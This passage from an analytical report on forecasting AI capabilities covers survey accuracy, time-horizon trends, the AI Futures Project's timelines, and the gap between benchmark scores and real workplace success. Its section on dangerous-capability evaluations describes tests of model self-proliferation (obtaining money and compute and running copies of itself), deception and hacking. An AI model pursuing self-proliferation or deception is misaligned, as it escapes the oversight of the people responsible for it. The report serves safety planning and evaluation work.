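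Many respondents doubted that a model could give novices meaningful help with a biological or chemical weapon. Epoch AI thinks this doubt was the main reason they underestimated that rating, and notes that superforecasters and biology experts made the same mistake in another study.

Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure in the survey explains only part of the underestimate. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion. Respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

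Most respondents had heard of the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and social media, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Those who expected this so early predicted benchmark scores slightly less accurately than the rest, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. A strong view about when AI will overtake people is therefore a poor basis for choosing forecasters of next year's scores. The 2026 survey, which the AI Futures Project announced in January, covers benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work, and its forecasts can't be scored until the year ends.

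### Ten tasks for 2026

Cotra's January predictions concerned tasks instead of scores. In each of five fields she named an easier task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. This is how she judged them on 13 August:

| Field | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon, as well as a ten-year-old: done | Slay the Spire 2, as well as a practised top player: not done |
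| Logistics | A child's birthday party: unclear | A wedding with 100 guests: not done |
| Video | A coherent 4-minute film: close | A festival-quality film of over 10 minutes: not done |
| Game design | A simple two-hour visual novel: probably done | A ten-hour game as good as an admired one: not done |
| Mathematics | The hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad: done | A publishable paper: ambiguous |

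Cotra concludes that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. But her probabilities may still prove accurate. If AI makes the short film by December, and she counts the visual novel and the mathematics paper as done, AI will have done four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones, matching her probabilities of 80% and 20%. She also warns that she chose tasks that are easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI too. The wedding, which takes months of dealing with other people, was far from done.

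### Forecasts attached to dangerous-capability tests

A safety team can avoid many arguments about whether a prediction came true by asking forecasters about tests it has already built. Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues did this at Google DeepMind in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They tested Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation (obtaining money and computers and running copies of themselves) and reasoning about themselves. They found no strong abilities in these areas, but they did find early signs of some. When a model failed a self-proliferation task, they estimated how many bits of expert help it would have needed to succeed. An expert who picks the best of eight suggested next steps supplies three bits. If a newer model needs fewer bits than its predecessor, it has improved even if both fail the task.

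The team then commissioned professional forecasters to predict when models would score highly on these tests. Their typical predictions ranged from 2025 to 2029, depending on the ability.

For cybersecurity, the early end of that range looks right. The Gemini models could solve only fairly easy hacking puzzles, but by the end of 2025 the best model solved 82% of Cybench, and in 2026 OpenAI's Astra built working attacks on a hardened browser. These are different tests, so scoring the forecasts properly would require running the original tests on later models. This is easy enough for hacking puzzles, but the persuasion tests would need new human participants. The later forecast dates also haven't arrived yet.

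### Anthropic's forecast and its critic

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt tried to make this testable. On his reading, such a system could do virtually all AI research without human help, and the forecast fails if AI clearly can't do so by July 2027. Anthropic gave no probability, so he assumed it meant about 50%. His own probability was 6%. If the forecast fails, his Brier score (lower is better) will be 0.004 and Anthropic's will be 0.25. If it comes true, his will be 0.88 and Anthropic's will still be 0.25.

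Greenblatt also worked backwards from early 2027 to the milestones that should come before it. Research engineers would be working 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost 3 times by June and 5 times by September. But these milestones were hard to check. In an April survey, Anthropic staff estimated the speed-up from AI at about 4 times, well ahead of schedule, while Greenblatt's private estimate, for research work as a whole, was 1.7.

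As Greenblatt understood it, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had already been wrong in predicting that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025.

Greenblatt's main argument against the larger forecast was that it required progress far above the trend. He wrote that the trend implied a time horizon of 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours at 80% by the end of 2026. Mythos Preview reached both figures in April, about eight months early. Greenblatt has since revised his views. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he expects horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas.

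This doesn't show that Anthropic was right, because its forecast covers far more than programming and hasn't been resolved yet. Greenblatt has also overestimated progress. Early in 2025 he found the case for very rapid progress that year fairly compelling. That case suggested an 8-hour horizon by August, but no model reached it, and GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours.

### How the AI Futures Project combines trends with judgement

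The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains the group's later forecasting model. The model starts from METR's time-horizon trend, and each author guesses what time horizon would let AI replace a company's whole programming staff. The model then adjusts the trend for slower growth in compute, AI's help with research and the possibility that doublings get easier. It runs many simulations, varying the uncertain quantities, and the authors adjust the result if they distrust it. In December 2025 Eli Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data.

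The guesses strongly affect the forecast date. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That cut removes 1.58 doublings, which at the four-month doubling time he now assumed brings the date forward by about six months without any new measurement.

In August the group added two more starting points, revenue and "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate, so the wait is

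d × log₂((U − 1) ÷ (u − 1)),

where u is uplift now, U is the uplift at which AI can replace the programmers and d is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's estimates, as the AI Futures Project gives them, were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5 months. This gives 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and a date of about May 2028. With the Anthropic survey's figure of 4 for present uplift, the date would be September 2027. With 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as a lower bound, it would be spring 2030.

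All three starting points gave similar dates, which made the authors slightly more confident. This agreement is weak evidence, because the same people chose the inputs each time and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that fitted their existing views.

Their dates have moved a lot:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo); superhuman programmer (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
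| Around the end of 2025 | AI replaces all programmers | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AI replaces all programmers | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | AI replaces all researchers, a harder milestone | 2027 | 2027 |

The move to later dates in 2025 came less from new evidence than from rethinking the model, especially how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the programming. The moves back to earlier dates came largely from data. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) cites METR's new task suite and faster recent growth in time horizons.

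The November change followed METR's report on Anthropic. If progress is twice as fast as before and would be 1.2 times as fast without AI, AI is multiplying the pace by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one. They had published that version less than three months earlier.

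They then kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, and in those the median date for replacing all researchers was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. This use of new evidence is reasonable if the model is sound and an unlikely case has occurred, but if the model is fundamentally wrong, the few remaining simulations may be wrong too. The filter also relies on a single estimate, which METR considers very uncertain.

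*AI 2027* has a better record than its reputation for extreme speed might suggest. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so something due after 12 months would take about 18. In August the group put the pace at 70% to 90%. The group was grading its own predictions, and the result depends on how it combines the measures. The paper gives 58% to 66% when it averages by category, but a mean of 75% when every prediction counts equally. The scenario was also faster than its authors' middle forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of those authors, suggested reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

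### Are the errors systematic?

Forecasters' large underestimates of benchmark progress in 2021 and 2022 had mostly disappeared by 2025. Multiplying predicted gains by seven, a correction based on Steinhardt's contest, would have put the forecasts for four of AI Digest's five benchmarks above 100%. In the 2025 results, the average ratio of actual to predicted gain is only about 1.2, and it comes from five benchmarks that tend to rise together. That is too little to justify a fixed correction. Forecasters can do better by starting from the recent trend and giving a reason for any departure from it, which would have helped with Cybench and LEAP's 8-hour question.

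Forecasts of real-world effects err in different directions depending on the question. AI Digest's respondents underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. *AI 2027* made the same two errors, and its authors now think they also overestimated how much AI was speeding up research when they wrote it. Telling forecasters to expect more, or less, on every question would have improved some of these forecasts and worsened others. Epoch AI recommends collecting more data on real-world effects, since forecasters had much less to extrapolate from there. With more data, they could correct their forecasts for each kind of question separately.

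Intervals are easier to correct than medians. If only 60% of results fall inside a group's 80% intervals, its next intervals should be wider. But a safety team depends most on the far end of the distribution, where past results are least informative. With the invented costs used earlier, a developer should start preparing once the chance of a dangerous ability passes about 5%. A developer that had applied this rule to Kokotajlo's August forecast, treating a 1.7-fold speed-up as the danger, would have decided not to prepare.

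## Checking whether forecast scores carry over to real work

A forecaster can predict next year's benchmark score exactly and still be wrong about what people will be able to do with the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program can check 40% of the tasks in a job. Models improve from 50% to 90% success on those tasks, and from 20% to 30% on the rest. The score on a benchmark made of the checkable tasks rises by 40 points, but success across the whole job rises by only 22, from 32% to 54%. The gap between the two doubles from 18 points to 36.

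### Why tests favour what models learn fastest

Evaluators run each task many times, so they want tasks that a program can score. Developers want the same kind of task for reinforcement learning, which has to reward every good attempt. Newsroom America notes that this kind of training has driven the gains in programming and mathematics, and is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Benchmarks therefore contain a lot of the work that training improves most.

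Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's list of differences between its tasks and real ones. Few of the tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize a single mistake. An agent that tries a command and then tries another when it fails does well on such tasks, but the same habit could be disastrous on a company's live database. Lee adds that people in a workplace may disagree, even afterwards, about whether somebody did a task well.

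### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified accepts a software fix if it passes automatic tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four people who maintain three of the benchmark's open-source projects reviewed 296 fixes written by five AI models. METR did not tell them which fixes came from AI.

Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent reviewers, so METR also gave them 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns 34% into 50%. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. The models scored 24 points lower on average under human review than on the tests. Some fixes were rejected for poor style, but others broke other code or failed to solve the problem.

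The evidence that the gap is widening is much weaker. Scores under review rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5). When METR kept only the models that had led the field at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1).

The size of the gap affects forecast dates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes by the automatic tests and about 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions. The difference is 2.6 doublings, which would take more than nine months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. Both horizons are rough because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

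METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their code, and better prompting might have fixed many of the faults. Part of the gap is therefore due to weak elicitation. The finding still helps explain why METR found in early 2025 that AI slowed open-source developers down, even though the best models could then solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified.

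### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

In METR's report of 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues also gave models work that depends on human judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. The researchers found none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had already used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments in its September tests of Claude Opus 5.5.

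Models are also improving at designing evaluations. A year ago METR rated them "clearly below the bar", and it now rates newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A design can meet a minimum standard without being worth using, which may explain how both verdicts can be true. But forecasters can't extrapolate a trend from two verbal grades, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. If models keep lagging at this work, AI will speed up building new models more than testing them.

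### What OpenAI's agents finish on their own

AI companies have begun to publish how often agents succeed at work that their own researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October, agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

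The rates vary widely by type of work. Two of the rates come from a Russian-language article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
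| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

Agents do worst at writing the code that serves models, even though a program can test much of it, so automatic checking can't fully explain this order. Perhaps they struggle because the code has to fit a large system they know little about. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of human effort to correct.

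OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (September 2026) describes how the company had measured its agents' success until then. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI sorted the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably raised the success rate, because agents tend to do badly on work that is hard to judge. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, so it matters whether a published rate counts only unaided successes.

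OpenAI warns that part of the rise since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. If researchers gave agents equal numbers of monitoring and serving-code tasks, the agents would complete 52% of them at the rates in the table. If monitoring grew to three-quarters of the work, they would complete 66% without having improved. The September report found notable growth in monitoring and technical help, the two types of work at which agents do best. But it also found researchers delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would hide some improvement. OpenAI could separate the two effects by weighting each month's rates by the same mix of tasks.

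Agents can be very useful even if they fail most two-to-four-hour tasks when working alone. In an internal OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). This comparison closely resembles OpenAI's definition of "high" ability in AI self-improvement, so a low rate of unaided success does not prove that a model is below that threshold.

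### Are the real horizons 33 times shorter?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the newsletter writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do inside OpenAI and Google. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for vague or impossible requests and faulty tools.

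Naam compares these with benchmark horizons extrapolated from capability-index scores, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five index points. The extrapolated horizons are roughly 9 hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times its figure, and 6 hours for Google, which is 41 times its figure. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation. Claude Mythos Preview's measured 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes is only 12 times OpenAI's figure, though OpenAI's October models were newer and probably stronger.

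It is also unclear whose working time the companies' figures represent. METR's task lengths are for skilled people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. OpenAI's September report refers only to the time "a human would take". The 33-fold gap shrinks to 3.3-fold if OpenAI's estimates are for experts who know the project and the full factor of ten applies, but it stays the same if they are for newcomers.

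Both sides of the comparison use 80% success, but the choice of that level makes a big difference. Fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's two published rates for each month, and treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (the geometric midpoints), gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
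| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The fit is very rough because it uses only two data points per month, and the 80% horizons lie far below the data's range of two to eight hours. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since Naam adjusted the rates and the ones used here are unadjusted. Still, the same data show fast progress at one success rate and almost none at the other. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts implied.

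Impossible requests could produce some of this pattern. If nobody could complete 10% of the requests, an agent would need to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, but on only 56% of them to reach 50%. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, and Naam says the uncertainty in the adjustment doesn't change the main conclusions much.

Tests and workplace use also differ in their tasks and in how much effort people put in. Evaluators write clear instructions and try to get the best out of a model, while a busy researcher may type one line and give up after a poor answer. Workplace rates therefore measure ordinary use, so Naam's figures are more relevant to whether AI could take over a company's research than to what a determined attacker could do with it.

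Nobody seriously disputes the gap between test scores and real work, but people disagree about what it means. OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original suite. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) argued that even if METR's measurements were off by a factor of ten, the trend would lead in under a decade to agents that can do many software tasks lasting days or weeks.

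Naam accepts that exponential growth can close large gaps. The more serious part of the critique is his claim that real horizons are growing more slowly than benchmark ones. A 33-fold gap would take 18 months to close if real horizons doubled every 3.6 months, about two years if they doubled every 5 months, and about eight years if they doubled every 19 months.

### Measuring the gap and making two forecasts

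Evaluators can measure the gap by testing the model on a random sample of tasks that people actually needed done. The sample should include tasks that are hard to judge, and it should be kept private so that later models can't train on it. The model should have the same scaffold and token budget as on the benchmark. Otherwise the gap would reflect differences in elicitation as well as in tasks. The people who would use the results should score them without knowing who produced them, with some human work mixed in, as METR did. Evaluators should also record how long each task would take an insider and a newcomer.

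If the true success rate on real work is around 50% and evaluators already know the benchmark score precisely, they need about 35 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a 24-point gap between the two at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a 10-point change in that gap from one date to another, they would need about 390 tasks at each date. They can reduce that number by giving every new model the same tasks, which also keeps the mix of tasks constant.

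With a time horizon, the gap is the benchmark horizon divided by the real one. If the benchmark horizon doubles every b months and the real one every r months, the gap itself doubles every

1 ÷ (1/b − 1/r)

months. For 3.6 and 5 months, that is about 13 months. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a horizon of 16 hours on the benchmark and 2 hours on real tasks, and a planner wants to know when each will reach 160 hours.

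| Forecast | Doubling time | Time to 160 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 3.6 months | 12 months |
| Real work, if the gap stays eightfold | 3.6 months | 23 months |
| Real work, if the gap widens | 5 months | 32 months |

The planner should report the real-work forecast separately from the benchmark forecast, as a range of 23 to 32 months. Safeguards against misuse should be ready by the earlier date if attackers can easily check their results and retry. The later dates are better for predicting when AI will change a workplace.

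Outsiders without access to a company's tasks can use public projects. One is the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR used it to compare agents and people by cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people needed about 16 hours for each 1% speed-up, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5% in total. The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle be integrated, though many weren't very original. Evaluators can also study their own staff's work. METR analysed 5,305 transcripts of its technical staff using Claude Code to put an upper limit on how much agents raised the staff's productivity.

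### The cost of waiting for workplace data

Success rates on real work come late because people have to use a model before anyone can count how often it succeeds. OpenAI published its first success rates, for January to July, in September. The newest model in METR's code-review study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. By the time the study came out in March 2026, Anthropic had released two stronger models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

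Such delays use up lead time, just as infrequent testing does, so the warning must come earlier by the length of the delay. An evaluator who waits for workplace data to confirm that a model has reached the danger threshold has no time left to prepare.

Evaluators can rarely measure dangerous abilities safely in real use. For hacking, real use means an actual attack, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. They can instead measure the gap on similar legitimate work, such as finding and repairing flaws in their own organisation's software. Attackers may face a smaller gap, because they need only one attempt to succeed and don't have to write code that a maintainer would accept. Keeping the benchmark date as the deadline for safeguards is therefore safer, even when the measured gap suggests there is more time.
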